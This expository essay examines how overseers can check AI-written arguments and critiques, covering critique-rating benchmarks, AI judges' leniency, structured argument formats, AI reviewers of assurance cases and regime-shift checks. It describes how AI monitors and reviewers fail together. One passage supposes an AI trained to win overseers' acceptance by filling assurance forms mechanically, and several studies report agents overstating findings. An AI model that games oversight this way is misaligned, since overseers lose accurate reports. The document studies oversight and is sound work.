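Newer AI systems are better at judging arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents an index that combines three benchmarks. An enlarged LMCA, with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, makes up 60% of the score. Tests of consistency, such as whether a system ever considers "A and B" more likely than A alone, make up 20%, and multiple-choice questions on decision theory make up the other 20%.

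In August 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Random guessing scores zero. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91, because human ratings are noisy and even an ideal judge would get only about 85 on LMCA:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024 with no sign of slowing, so systems released after August may well have narrowed the gap. The researchers loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate in about a year.

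A system that scores near the ceiling on LMCA could still be poor at filtering critiques. According to Epoch AI, an organization that tracks progress in AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between a system's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Ratings can be consistently too generous without lowering this correlation. Suppose a system rated every critique halfway between the experts' average and 1, so that 0 became 0.5 and 0.6 became 0.8. The correlation would still be perfect, but an overseer who acted on every critique rated 0.5 or higher would act on all of them.

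The index measures how well AI systems judge critiques, not how well they write them. To test writing, the researchers have one system write a new critique of a position in LMCA and a second system rate it after seeing the rubric and the human ratings of existing critiques. They report that the second system's ratings are fairly accurate, and they hope to add such a test to the index.

### Counterexamples that experts reject

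In practice, AI systems can be too ready to accept critiques, as Drucker and Mahowald (2026) found in *The Counterexample Game*. They studied a simple kind of critique, the counterexample to a definition, in which a critic argues that a general statement gets wrong a case it is supposed to cover. They started with short definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend" and "expert". For ten rounds, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 proposed a counterexample and another copy revised the definition to deal with it.

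The two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy then rated 60 of the counterexamples, and so did Opus 4.5. The people accepted 32% as valid on average, while Opus accepted 60%.

Some of this is reasonable disagreement. Any two of the people agreed on only 57% to 78% of the counterexamples, and Opus agreed with the majority on 68%. But in 96 of the 108 cases where a person and Opus disagreed about a counterexample, Opus accepted it and the person rejected it. When Opus accepted a counterexample, a given person agreed only 47% of the time, compared with 90% when Opus rejected one. An overseer who used Opus to filter a critic's objections could therefore discard with some confidence the ones it rejected, but would still have to check the ones it accepted.

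Everyone accepted a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game as a counterexample to "a game is an activity done for fun". A later counterexample was children's make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people said this isn't a game, but Opus accepted the counterexample, partly on the grounds that developmental psychologists and game theorists call such make-believe a game. Under the LMCA rubric, such appeals to authority don't make a critique stronger.

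Drucker and Mahowald used only one AI judge, Opus, so other judges may be stricter. Opus was also judging the work of another copy of itself, which could have made it more lenient.

Longer exchanges between critic and writer didn't help much. In a separate experiment, three AI systems from different developers took turns at both roles for 50 rounds. Definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but their accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples that Opus rated as valid fell from 48% to 9%. Later definitions often became lists of special cases. A report that goes back and forth between a writer and a critic might similarly collect caveats while the assumption that matters remains untested. The study had no human comparison, so it's possible that people would do no better over 50 quick rounds.

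### How many flags are correct

Whether an overseer should believe a critic also depends on how common level shifts are. Take some invented figures. Out of 1,000 arguments, 5% contain a level shift, and a critic flags 80% of those and 15% of the sound ones. The share of its flags that are correct is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.04 / 0.1825 ≈ 22%

The critic flags about 182 arguments, and only 40 of them contain a level shift. If the overseer needs half an hour to check each flag, finding those 40 takes about 91 hours. An overseer who finds that nearly four out of five flags are false alarms may also start to dismiss the correct ones.

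Of the about 818 arguments that the critic doesn't flag, 10 contain a level shift, which is 1.2%, compared with 5% before the critic's review.

Changing one figure at a time shows what would make the flags more reliable.

| Arguments with a level shift | Flawed arguments flagged | Sound arguments flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 15% | 22% |
| 5% | 100% | 15% | 26% |
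| 5% | 80% | 3% | 58% |
| 25% | 80% | 15% | 64% |

A critic would become much more believable by raising fewer false alarms, but only slightly more believable by catching every level shift. Requiring critics to give evidence that an assumption fails in the specific case should remove many false alarms, because they could no longer flag an argument just by saying "the assumptions are unrealistic". It would also remove some correct flags where nobody has collected the evidence, so an overseer might keep unsupported flags in a separate list to test.

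For AI-written research, 5% may be too low, because Singha Roy and colleagues classified many conclusions as materially misleading. Not all of these were level shifts, however.

An overseer could also use two critics and read only the arguments that both flag. If each has the rates in the first row and they err independently, both will flag 32 of the 50 flawed arguments and about 21 of the 950 sound ones, so 60% of the joint flags will be correct. But this calculation, like the three-reviewers report, assumes independent errors. If both critics object to the same harmless idealizations, all of their false alarms could coincide. They would then jointly flag about 142 sound arguments, and if their correct flags still overlapped only by chance, 18% of the joint flags would be correct, a smaller share than with one critic.

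## Structured argument formats

An AI critic has to notice that a premise is missing before it can object. An overseer can make this easier by requiring the author to fill in a form with a place for the premise. Philosophers and engineers have designed several such forms. Some only require the author to name the conditions under which the argument would fail. Others also require evidence that those conditions don't hold in the case at hand, which an argument with a level shift lacks.

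### Toulmin's layout

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought formal logic was a poor guide to how people defend their claims. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he divided an argument into six parts instead of premises and a conclusion. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their *Introduction* to a book of essays on Toulmin, explain how the parts emerge when a challenger asks what a claim is based on, how the arguer gets from that basis to the claim, and why anyone should accept that kind of step.

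| Part | What it contains | The three-reviewers argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | The review process misses 0.1% of serious errors |
| Data | The facts the arguer starts from | In testing, each reviewer missed 10% of serious errors |
| Warrant | The rule that leads from such data to such a claim | Multiplying reviewers' miss rates gives the share of errors they all miss |
| Backing | The support for the rule | The multiplication rule in any probability textbook |
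| Qualifier | The strength of the conclusion | "Presumably" |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the rule doesn't apply | Unless the reviewers tend to miss the same errors |

The rebuttal is the condition that the company's report dropped. But an author can complete Toulmin's layout without checking whether the rebuttal applies. In Toulmin's best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject, unless both his parents were foreigners. An official deciding on Harry's passport still needs to ask about his parents.

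The backing can also reassure a reader too easily. Textbooks support multiplying the probabilities of independent events, so the author can fill in this row truthfully without learning anything about the company's reviewers. Hitchcock and Verheij describe a stricter standard from the philosopher Robert Pinto, who considers a warrant reliable only if it tends to work in the circumstances where people typically rely on it. By that standard, the backing would have to include evidence about AI reviewers. Kohli's finding that nine AI judges were all wrong together far more often than independence predicts would count against the warrant.

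Authors may also put a statement in the wrong row. James Klumpp, who teaches speech communication, reports that students have great difficulty telling data from warrants. An AI system that listed "the reviewers are independent" under data would be presenting an untested condition as a finding.

### Walton's critical questions

Douglas Walton sorted everyday arguments into common patterns, called argumentation schemes, and gave each scheme a list of critical questions. One scheme is the argument from analogy, in which something holds in one case and the arguer concludes that it holds in a similar one. An argument from a model to its target has much the same form. For the three reviewers, the main questions and their answers would be:

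- Does the result hold in the first case? Yes, three independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors jointly miss 0.1%.
- Are the two cases similar in the respects that matter? The individual miss rates are the same, but nobody has tested whether the company's reviewers err independently.
- Are there differences that weaken the argument? The reviewers may have learned from much the same text.
- Is there another similar case where the result fails? Yes, Kohli's nine AI judges.

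These questions go further than Toulmin's rebuttal because the author has to answer them for the case at hand. The last one is particularly useful because answering it requires the author to look for a failure elsewhere. But the questions' usefulness depends heavily on choosing the right scheme. If the author treats the multiplication rule as expert opinion, the questions will be about whether statisticians are competent and agree, and the answers will all be reassuring.

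According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Yuan and Kelly adapted argument schemes with questions for judging how plausible engineers' safety arguments are. Most software for assessing such arguments mainly checks their structure and helps much less with their content.

### Goals, context and assumptions

Engineers who build cars, aircraft or medical devices often have to write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a defined use in a defined environment. If it concerns safety, they call it a safety case. An assurance case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

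Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, partly under Toulmin's influence, to show such arguments as diagrams. Its current definition is in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club. Claims appear as goals, evidence as solutions, and the reasoning that connects a goal to its supporting goals as a strategy. Written out as text, the three-reviewers argument might look like this:

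- Goal: The review process misses no more than 0.1% of serious errors.
- Context: The serious errors that occur in the company's own research.
- Strategy: Argument by multiplying the reviewers' miss rates.
- Assumption: The reviewers' misses are independent.
- Supporting goals: Each of the three reviewers misses 10% of serious errors.
- Solutions: The results of testing each reviewer.

The context limits the scope of the claim, so a reader can check whether the test errors resembled the ones in the company's research. The assumption applies to everything below the strategy. But GSN defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so an author can follow the notation without providing any evidence of independence.

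The standard contains a very similar example, in which an author claims that a system fails less than once in a million years and adds, as context, that it has no common-mode failures (single causes that disable several components at once). The standard corrects this by moving the second statement to an assumption box, which helps the reader find it but doesn't make it any better supported.

Other advice in the standard comes closer to preventing a level shift. It warns against putting claims inside strategies, because nothing else in the diagram can support them there. "Argument by multiplying the reviewers' independent miss rates" would break this rule, because it includes the crucial claim that the miss rates are independent. Reviewers of an assurance case should also check for dependency, since two pieces of evidence may rest on the same flawed model, and for relevance, since tests of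 an old software version may reveal little about the new one. SCSC also warns against making a claim too narrow. For example, an argument that a system is safe on Tuesdays doesn't help someone who has to approve it for the whole week.

### Side-claims and defeaters

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a more demanding format, in which the supporting claims in each step should guarantee the conclusion wherever possible. If they don't, the author adds a side-claim that closes the gap, which needs its own evidence. In the example of the three reviewers, the side-claim would be that their misses are close enough to independent for the multiplication to be accurate. An author who has no evidence yet can insert a placeholder labelled "something missing here", which stays in the argument as a reminder.

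Their main example concerns reliability tests of the kind used for some nuclear systems. An analyst first presents a test report as direct evidence of a low failure rate, then splits the argument into two steps because the report only establishes that the system passed N tests. Inferring a failure rate from that requires a statistical model, so the analyst adds a side-claim that the model is valid and correctly applied.

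Writing this down also exposes a vague phrase. Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures in between, so the analyst changes the claim to N successive tests without a failure, and no other failures. If the chance of failure on each test is p, and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If a system fails once in a thousand tests on average, the chance that it passes 3,000 independent tests in a row is about 5%. A run of 3,000 successes is therefore good evidence that the system fails less often than that in tests. Whether it fails that rarely in service depends on how closely the tests resemble real use.

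Assurance 2.0 also requires a search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the fact that the three reviewers learned from much the same text. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a test in which all three reviewers missed the same five errors out of 100. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to build a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false, because people building a case for a system tend to overlook evidence against it.

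To judge evidence, they recommend asking how well it distinguishes a claim from its negation. One measure they discuss is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where e is the evidence and c the claim. It is near 1 for strong evidence and zero for evidence that is equally likely either way. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise using such measures informally, but the three reviewers show how much the numbers can reveal. Three reviewers with a shared blind spot could easily come from three developers and never see one another's comments, so these facts score close to zero as evidence of independence.

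The score is higher for a test on 100 known errors in which none gets past all three reviewers. The probability of this result is about 90% if the misses are independent and 0.6% if there is a 5% blind spot, so the score is 0.99, which is excellent evidence against a blind spot that large. But if the blind spot covers only one error in a thousand, the probability is 82%. The score against that alternative is 0.05, so the test is almost worthless for ruling it out.

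Sources disagree about how far to take this. SCSC regards assurance arguments as generally inductive, meaning that their premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it, and warns reviewers against "chasing an unattainable deductive argument". Someone can always think of another circumstance that would break an inference. Bloomfield and Rushby run into this problem when one of their steps needs the side-claim that they have listed every source of doubt. They aren't sure they have, so they add an unsupported entry for "other doubts". This seems the right response, because an overseer then knows the list may be incomplete.

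Assurance 2.0 also multiplies the confidence levels of the supporting claims to get confidence in the main claim, provided that the supporting claims are independent. With 20 claims at 99% each, this gives 82%. The assumption of independence matters little here, because the 20 doubts of 1% add up to 20%, so confidence must be at least 80% however the claims are related. More elaborate calculations are riskier. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases and got implausible results from all of them by altering the methods' own examples.

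*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI systems. Under its rule, the main claim has no support until the team has either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The company could therefore rely on the three reviewers without testing whether they are independent, but someone would have to explicitly accept the doubt about their independence.

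### Context of use

In 2018, the American engineering society ASME published V&V 40, a standard for computer simulations of medical devices. Before judging a simulation, users of the standard state the question they want to answer and the context of use, which is the simulation's specific role and scope in answering it. They then consider how much the decision relies on the simulation and how serious a wrong decision would be. A simulation that largely determines a decision where an error would be dangerous needs much stronger evidence than one that supplements a clinical trial.

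In the three-reviewer example, the question is whether the company can use research without further checks once it has passed AI review. The context of use is that the multiplication provides the only estimate of how many errors get through. Because the company has no other evidence and a mistake could have serious consequences, it should require strong evidence for the estimate.

V&V 40 also requires users to assess how relevant their tests are to the context of use. The company tested its reviewers one at a time, but its decision depends on the errors that all three miss. Anyone who wrote down both facts together would probably see the problem. Unlike a chemical model's applicability domain, which describes the molecules the model covers, a context of use also includes the decision that depends on the model.

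### Filling in boxes without thinking

A common objection to all these formats is that authors can fill them in without thinking. An author can write "The reviewers are assumed to be independent" in an assumption box without considering what would happen if they weren't. An AI system trained to produce reports that overseers accept could become very good at writing such entries.

Even careful authors may fill in a GSN context box without committing themselves to anything. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, found that authoritative definitions of the context box allow several readings. If a safety argument has a context box labelled "control system definition", the author may be claiming that the system in operation matches this definition, specifying which system the argument is about, or directing the reader to a document. Only the first of these is a claim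 that could be false. A context box labelled "reviewer independence: see Appendix B" would be similarly ambiguous, since the author might intend only a reference while the overseer assumes that Appendix B contains evidence.

One reply is to make each entry more specific. Graydon describes a variant of GSN, proposed by Hawkins and colleagues, in which anyone who includes a context item is claiming that it is what its label suggests and is fit for its role in the argument. A separate confidence argument then has to justify this claim. The company would have to explain to the reviewers why Appendix B is good enough to support the multiplication.

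*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording a reason for every defeater, such as a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the scope of the claim. The reason matters most when someone dismisses a defeater, because a later reviewer can then check why. "Dismissed: the reviewers come from different developers" is a poor reason, but an overseer can read it and disagree. The paper also warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence scores to create an "illusion of rigor".

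The overseer could also have someone other than the author fill in the form. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, use a language model to turn ordinary prose into a diagram of premises and conclusions, including premises the author left unstated. Their example is an argument that a teacher will have to pass every student because the college board doesn't want to lose tuition fees. The system adds the premises that the board will act to prevent failures and that the teacher has to follow the board's priorities. Applied to the three-reviewers report, it might add the premise that the reviewers err independently. Pirozelli and colleagues caution that it may also add trivial premises, so someone would still have to pick out the important ones.

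Engineers who work with structured formats mostly find them useful. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners. Of these, 17 had used structured notations, and many said the notations helped them organize information. Four had complaints, including one who thought the details of the notation distracted from the premises and reasoning. These opinions don't show whether readers find more errors in a structured argument than in the same argument written as prose, and there is little experimental evidence on that question.

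### AI systems as reviewers of assurance cases

Searching thoroughly for defeaters takes experts a lot of time, so researchers have begun to try language models. *CoDefeater* (2024) investigated whether the models could suggest defeaters in two case studies. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases, two of which were incomplete.

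The systems applied the four stages of review in the GSN standard, which run from understanding the argument to criticizing it. They received a simple request, step-by-step instructions, or those instructions with a worked example. With five repetitions, this produced 960 reviews. There was no answer key, so one of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

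The reviews often seemed better than they were. When the systems were given instructions and an example and asked to criticize an argument, their average scores for informativeness were between 1.1 and 1.3, close to perfect on a scale where lower is better, but their scores for usefulness were between 3.0 and 3.55. An overseer who judged these reviews by how well they explained themselves would have overrated them.

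The systems also made basic mistakes. In the safety case for a pump that delivers painkillers, two goals had the same label by mistake. Gemini reported that neither had any support, although one did. All four systems sometimes failed to notice goals that had no support. This is worrying because noticing that support is missing should be much easier than judging support that is present.

The systems' own ratings of the assurance cases hardly agreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine such reviews. Current AI systems are far more capable than these four, so the exact scores are out of date. The study also had no prose versions for comparison, so it can't show whether the format helped the reviewers.

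One of DeepSeek's objections came close to being useful. It identified two goals in a self-driving car's safety case that relied on the same test logs, which is a good reason to check for dependency. But it added only that if the logs weren't comprehensive, they might not support both goals, which could be said of any evidence.

### A list of what the study did not test

*SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a structured format catches claims that are too broad. The system, ScientistCrew, uses 30 AI agents to turn code and results into a scientific paper. One agent compiles a claim ledger, which lists every claim the paper may make, with its scope, evidence and strength. Other agents write the paper from the ledger, and an auditor checks each claim in the text against it. Ordinary software recalculates the numbers from the raw results.

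In an early test, the researchers planted six exaggerated claims and five wrong citations in a finished paper. The auditing agents found all of them in each of three attempts and raised two false alarms. Some of the planted claims contradicted the evidence outright, such as a claim that a result was significant when it wasn't.

Two people then checked five finished papers by hand, two written by ScientistCrew and three by a single AI agent. Of the 618 numbers in their check, one was wrong. The most common error, found in five sentences, was a claim broader than the study supported. For example, one paper's abstract begins "Label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", but the study tested only one linear classifier, logistic regression. On the tasks for which both systems wrote papers, both averaged 1.5 errors per paper, although ScientistCrew generated about ninety times as much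 text in the process. These four papers are too few for a fair comparison.

ScientistCrew's auditor had passed a similar sentence about linear classifiers because it could link the sentence to a supported ledger entry, even though the entry covered only logistic regression. When the same auditor read the finished paper without a ledger, it flagged the sentence. In this one example, the structured format made the error harder to catch because the auditor was checking whether the sentence had a supported entry, which is easier than checking whether the evidence covers the sentence.

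Nguyen and Bagci responded by adding a list of limits to the ledger. Each entry pairs a broader phrase that a writer might use with what the study tested. For example, the entry for "linear classifiers" records that the study tested only logistic regression. Software rejects any sentence that uses such a phrase to state a finding, unless the sentence cites other work, presents the phrase as a limit, or also names what the study tested. A claim with a word such as "every" must come with the number of settings it covers and the number in which it holds.

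They then ran the old and new auditors on the five papers. The table includes precision, the share of flags that were correct.

| Check | Overreaching sentences caught (of 5) | Acceptable sentences flagged (of 173) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old auditor | 3 | 24 | 3/27 = 11% |
| Auditor with limits | 4 | 21 | 4/25 = 16% |
| Software check alone | 2 | 12 | 2/14 = 14% |

The improvement comes from one more correct flag and three fewer false ones. Nguyen and Bagci wrote the new rules after seeing which sentences people had marked as overreaching, so the auditor may do worse on new papers. They say the results show the direction of the effect but not its size.

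Five out of six flags were still false alarms. But only about 3% of the sentences overreached, so a sentence flagged by the new auditor was nearly six times as likely to overreach as one picked at random. A reader could find four of the five errors by checking the 25 flagged sentences instead of all 178.

In the three-reviewers report, the ledger might contain the entry "if their misses are independent, the reviewers jointly miss 0.1% of serious errors". An auditor could match the summary's claim about the review process to this entry and pass it. If a list of limits included "the review process", with a note that the company had tested the reviewers only one at a time, the software would reject the summary's sentence. But the agent that compiles the list has to think of this limit, and a writer can still overreach using words that aren't on the list.

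### What a proof checker guarantees

The strictest format is a machine-checked proof. Its author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that each step follows. The author can't drop a condition between steps, as happened in the three-reviewers report. The formal theorem there would be that three independent events, each with a probability of 10%, all happen with a probability of 0.1%. Without the word "independent", the theorem would be false and Lean would not accept any proof of it.

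But Lean only checks what follows from the hypotheses, not whether they are true. An author can include the hypothesis that the company's reviewers err independently, and Lean will accept it without any evidence. It will even accept hypotheses that contradict each other. Suppose an author assumes that the misses are independent, that each reviewer misses 10% of errors, and that 5% of errors get past all three. These can't all be true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the author could then prove in Lean that no errors get through.

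The program also doesn't check the English summary of a theorem, where a level shift is most likely. For example, it could check a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s, without checking the summary of that result.

VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP. Roughly, P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those where it can quickly check a proposed solution. Whether P equals NP is the most famous question in the field. The conjecture is about formulas such as the permanent of a square table of numbers. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is

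ad + bc

while the better-known determinant is

ad − bc

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of a huge number of products, but the determinant can be computed in relatively few steps. VP ≠ VNP means that no method that only adds and multiplies ordinary numbers can compute the permanent in comparably few steps.

A real computer can also look at the individual digits of a number, compare two numbers, and choose its next step based on what it finds. The theorem doesn't cover programs that do these things, so it doesn't by itself settle whether P equals NP. The theorem also rules out a shortcut only for calculating the permanent, not for finding out whether it is odd. For a table of whole numbers, the permanent and the determinant are either both odd or both even, because they differ only in the signs of some terms, and changing a minus sign to a plus changes the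 total by an even number. A computer can therefore quickly find out whether the permanent is odd by calculating the determinant.

Summarizing the proof as "some problems have no quick solution" would therefore be a level shift, even though a machine has checked every step. Mathematicians could look for a theorem that connects the two questions, and Lean could check its proof too. But the company with three AI reviewers can only find out whether they miss the same errors by testing them together, because the answer depends on how the reviewers behave.

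## Tests on cases where a model is known to fail

If an overseer can't tell from an argument whether its model applies, they may be able to find out by testing the conclusion on a new case. The most useful cases are those where the model would fail if the author had misjudged its domain. Researchers can also use such cases to test overseers, by showing them arguments whose models fail and counting how often they notice the failure.

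### Muons and electrons in ice

Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave AI agents a research problem from particle physics. Some particle detectors consist of light sensors deep in ice. A fast charged particle gives off light as it crosses the ice, and each sensor records when photons arrive. The agents could simulate one sensor, with particles passing 10 to 25 metres away. They had to find out whether the arrival times can be used to tell muons from electrons.

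A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light in a cone, so the sensor first receives a sharp burst from the part of the path whose cone points at it. An electron almost immediately sets off a shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. One way to tell them apart is by the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. At 10 metres, this is about 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

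Eulig ran 28 episodes under four prompts, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 with two versions of Gemini 2.5. An episode counted as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if the agent's method worked in the conditions the agent presented as evidence, but the agent's explanation contradicted its data or covered conditions that the data didn't support.

| Prompt | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
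| Five-step procedure, including a search for possible errors | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Working measure supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Partly false hint supplied | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The total is 4 of 20 for Claude and 3 of 8 for Gemini. Claude's zero with the five-step procedure is less impressive than it looks, because four of those five agents ended up with a method they didn't explain, such as counting photons, and so gave no explanation that could be wrong. When Eulig supplied the working measure, all five Claude agents used it correctly and warned that it was unreliable at 25 metres, where only about four photons arrive per particle.

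One of the Gemini cases is a clear level shift. The agent measured how spread out the arrival times were, using their standard deviation. It argued that an electron's shower should spread the light out more than a muon's track does, at every distance tested. Its own results were:

| Distance | Electron spread | Muon spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5.68 ns | 4.73 ns |
| 20 m | 9.10 ns | 10.25 ns |
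| 25 m | 6.61 ns | 8.84 ns |

The rule holds at 10 metres and fails at the other two distances. Farther away, fewer photons reach the sensor, so a few late ones affect the spread more. Muons produce late photons partly by knocking electrons loose along their path, and the agent's explanation left these out. Across all the episodes that measured the spreads at 10 metres, the two were about equal, so even the result that fitted the rule may have been chance.

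The three Claude agents that went wrong on the open question were careful about the distances at which their method worked, but their explanation was false. They measured the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time span. At 10 metres this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, and at 25 metres it was 51% for both. The agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper initial burst, when in fact muons do.

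They had mostly measured the number of photons. At close range, electrons produce about eight times as many photons as muons do. With more photons, the last one tends to arrive later, which lengthens the time span and puts more of the others in its first quarter. This would happen even if both particles spread their light over time in the same way. If the delays followed an exponential distribution, an event with 114 photons (the median for electrons) would have about 72% of them in the first quarter, and an event with 14 (the median for muons) would have about 55%.

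An agent can also correct someone else's mistake and then make one of its own. All five Claude agents that received the partly false hint rejected the false part because their data contradicted it. One of them then chose the spread as its measure, explaining that a muon's track spreads its light over 10–15 nanoseconds, but its own figure for muons at 10 metres was 6.73, barely above the 6.52 for electrons.

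### The regime-shift check

Eulig proposes a simple test for such claims:

1. Extract the agent's explanation of why its method works.
2. Derive a signed prediction, which specifies which of two quantities should be larger, for a nearby condition that the agent did not use to support its claim.
3. Look up the data for that condition, or run one more simulation.
4. Compare. If the prediction is wrong, a person reviews the claim before anyone relies on it.

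The Gemini agent's explanation implies that electrons should have the larger spread at 20 metres. In the numbers the agent already had, their spread was smaller, 9.10 against 10.25, so the claim fails.

The same steps work for the three AI reviewers. If they err independently because they work separately, as the explanation for the 0.1% figure claims, the second reviewer should miss 10% of the errors that the first one missed, the same share it misses overall. With the 5% blind spot, it would miss about 53% of them. In a test on 100 known errors, the first reviewer would miss about ten, and the second would miss about five of those ten instead of one. If the company has already tested its reviewers on the same errors, it only has to count how many of the first reviewer's misses the second also missed.

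In Eulig's study, the regime-shift check flagged the four claims that were too general. The other three needed a second check, which uses the same data to calculate a measure already known to work and compares the results. This requires knowing the right measure in advance, so it isn't much use for a new discovery. Together the checks flagged all seven cases, but Eulig classified the episodes alone and designed the checks afterwards. The result therefore doesn't show how many new cases the checks would catch, or how many sound claims they would flag by mistake.

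One of the four flags came from a chance result. A Gemini agent claimed that muons have the larger spread, but in its run at 25 metres they had the smaller one (8.04 against 8.89 nanoseconds). Over all the runs at that distance, muons had the larger spread. Each run simulated only 50 particles, and the order came out wrong in 5 of 26 runs, so a check based on one run would reject a true rule about one time in five. The check flagged the agent's claim for the wrong reason, but the claim was still too broad because the spreads are about equal at 10 metres.

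An explanation can pass the check and still be wrong. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026), an AI agent inferred laws of motion from data about invented worlds whose laws differ slightly from familiar ones. In one world, drag increased with speed to the power of 1.6. All five of the agent's laws for that world predicted new data well enough to pass, but only one had the right form. In one case, the agent's analysis favoured a power of about 1.54, but the agent reported linear drag because that was simpler. In a world with an altered pendulum, a linear law passed with errors below 1%. The small-angle approximation has the same form, so the tests evidently didn't include swings large enough to expose the difference.

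Chauhan had completed only 22 of 60 planned trials, so the exact rates mean little. The completed trials include the opposite failure, in which a law of the right form predicts badly. For gravity, the agent found the right form four times out of five but passed the prediction test only once, probably because small errors grew over several orbits. A signed prediction is easier to get right, since only its direction has to be correct.

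A check is most informative where the rival explanations disagree clearly. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, use the example of the extra heating caused by carbon dioxide. If the concentration rises from C₀ to C, a linear formula gives the heating in watts per square metre as

5.35 × (C − C₀)/C₀

and the more accurate logarithmic one as

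5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

For a 10% rise, the two formulas give 0.54 and 0.51, which differ by 5%, so a test there would need very precise data. For a doubling, they give 5.35 and 3.71, so even a rough measurement could rule out the linear formula.

The check also needs a data source that the overseer trusts. Eulig used the simulator, which is itself a model. If an explanation agrees with the simulator at every distance, that supports the explanation for simulated ice, but someone still has to show that the simulator treats real ice correctly.

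### When there are no data to check against

When nobody can collect data in the new conditions, Eulig suggests using limiting cases, where the right answer is known for other reasons. For example, a pendulum balanced exactly upright stays there, so the period must grow without limit as the angle of release approaches 180°. The small-angle formula still gives 2.01 seconds for a one-metre pendulum. This shows that the formula fails for some large swings, but not where it starts to fail.

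In the reviewer example, a limiting case is three identical copies of one reviewer, which always give the same verdict. Each misses 10% of serious errors, so together they also miss 10%. Multiplying their miss rates still gives 0.1%, so the argument needs a premise about how the reviewers' errors differ.

If the company replies that its reviewers come from different developers, an overseer could look for a counterexample that meets this condition too. Litvak's test provides one, because its systems came from several developers and still missed seven errors in common. A counterexample shows that the argument doesn't establish its conclusion, but the company's own reviewers might still err independently. The overseer also has to make sure that the counterexample is a good one, and shouldn't leave that judgment to an AI system alone, because the AI judge in Drucker and Mahowald's study accepted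 nearly twice as many counterexamples as people did.

Another useful check is whether the model's result could have been different if the disputed factor were important. For example, multiplying miss rates gives 0.1% however much the misses overlap, so the result can't be evidence that the overlap is small.

### How to test the overseer

No published experiment seems to have tested specifically whether overseers recognize level shifts. The closest, by Ran and colleagues, tests AI systems as problem solvers rather than as overseers. Its problems cover 72 topics, mostly from atmospheric science. Each problem has versions that differ by one sentence, and a standard formula applies in one version but fails in another.

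The main group of systems scored 13 to 57 percentage points lower when the formula failed. Between 32% and 69% of their wrong answers were within 2% of the value the formula would give. A warning that the formula didn't apply improved accuracy by at most 8.4 points, but supplying the correct formula closed most of the gap.

Recognizing that a formula didn't apply wasn't always enough to prevent a wrong answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged the formula invalid in 32% of the cases where it failed and 6% of those where it worked. But its wrong answers matched the formula's value about equally often whether it had judged the formula valid or invalid. Leading systems that could reason before answering did much better, getting 97–99% right on a related set of 46 problems, so textbook formulas may now be too easy a test for them.

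An experiment on overseers could use the one-sentence change. The design proposed below combines parts of existing studies, and nobody appears to have run it.

Each item is an argument accompanied by a short file of facts about its case. The argument stays the same and only the file changes. For instance, the argument might multiply the reviewers' miss rates and conclude that less than 1% of serious errors get past all three. The file describes how the company tested them:

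- **Inside the domain:** all three reviewers examined the same 300 representative errors, and none got past all of them.
- **Outside the domain:** all three examined the same 300 errors, and 15 got past all of them.
- **Unknown:** each reviewer examined a different set of errors, so nobody knows how often they miss the same ones.

The correct verdict is that the conclusion is supported in the first version, almost certainly false in the second, and unsupported in the third. The third version is the purest level shift, because the conclusion may be true but the overseer has no reason to accept it.

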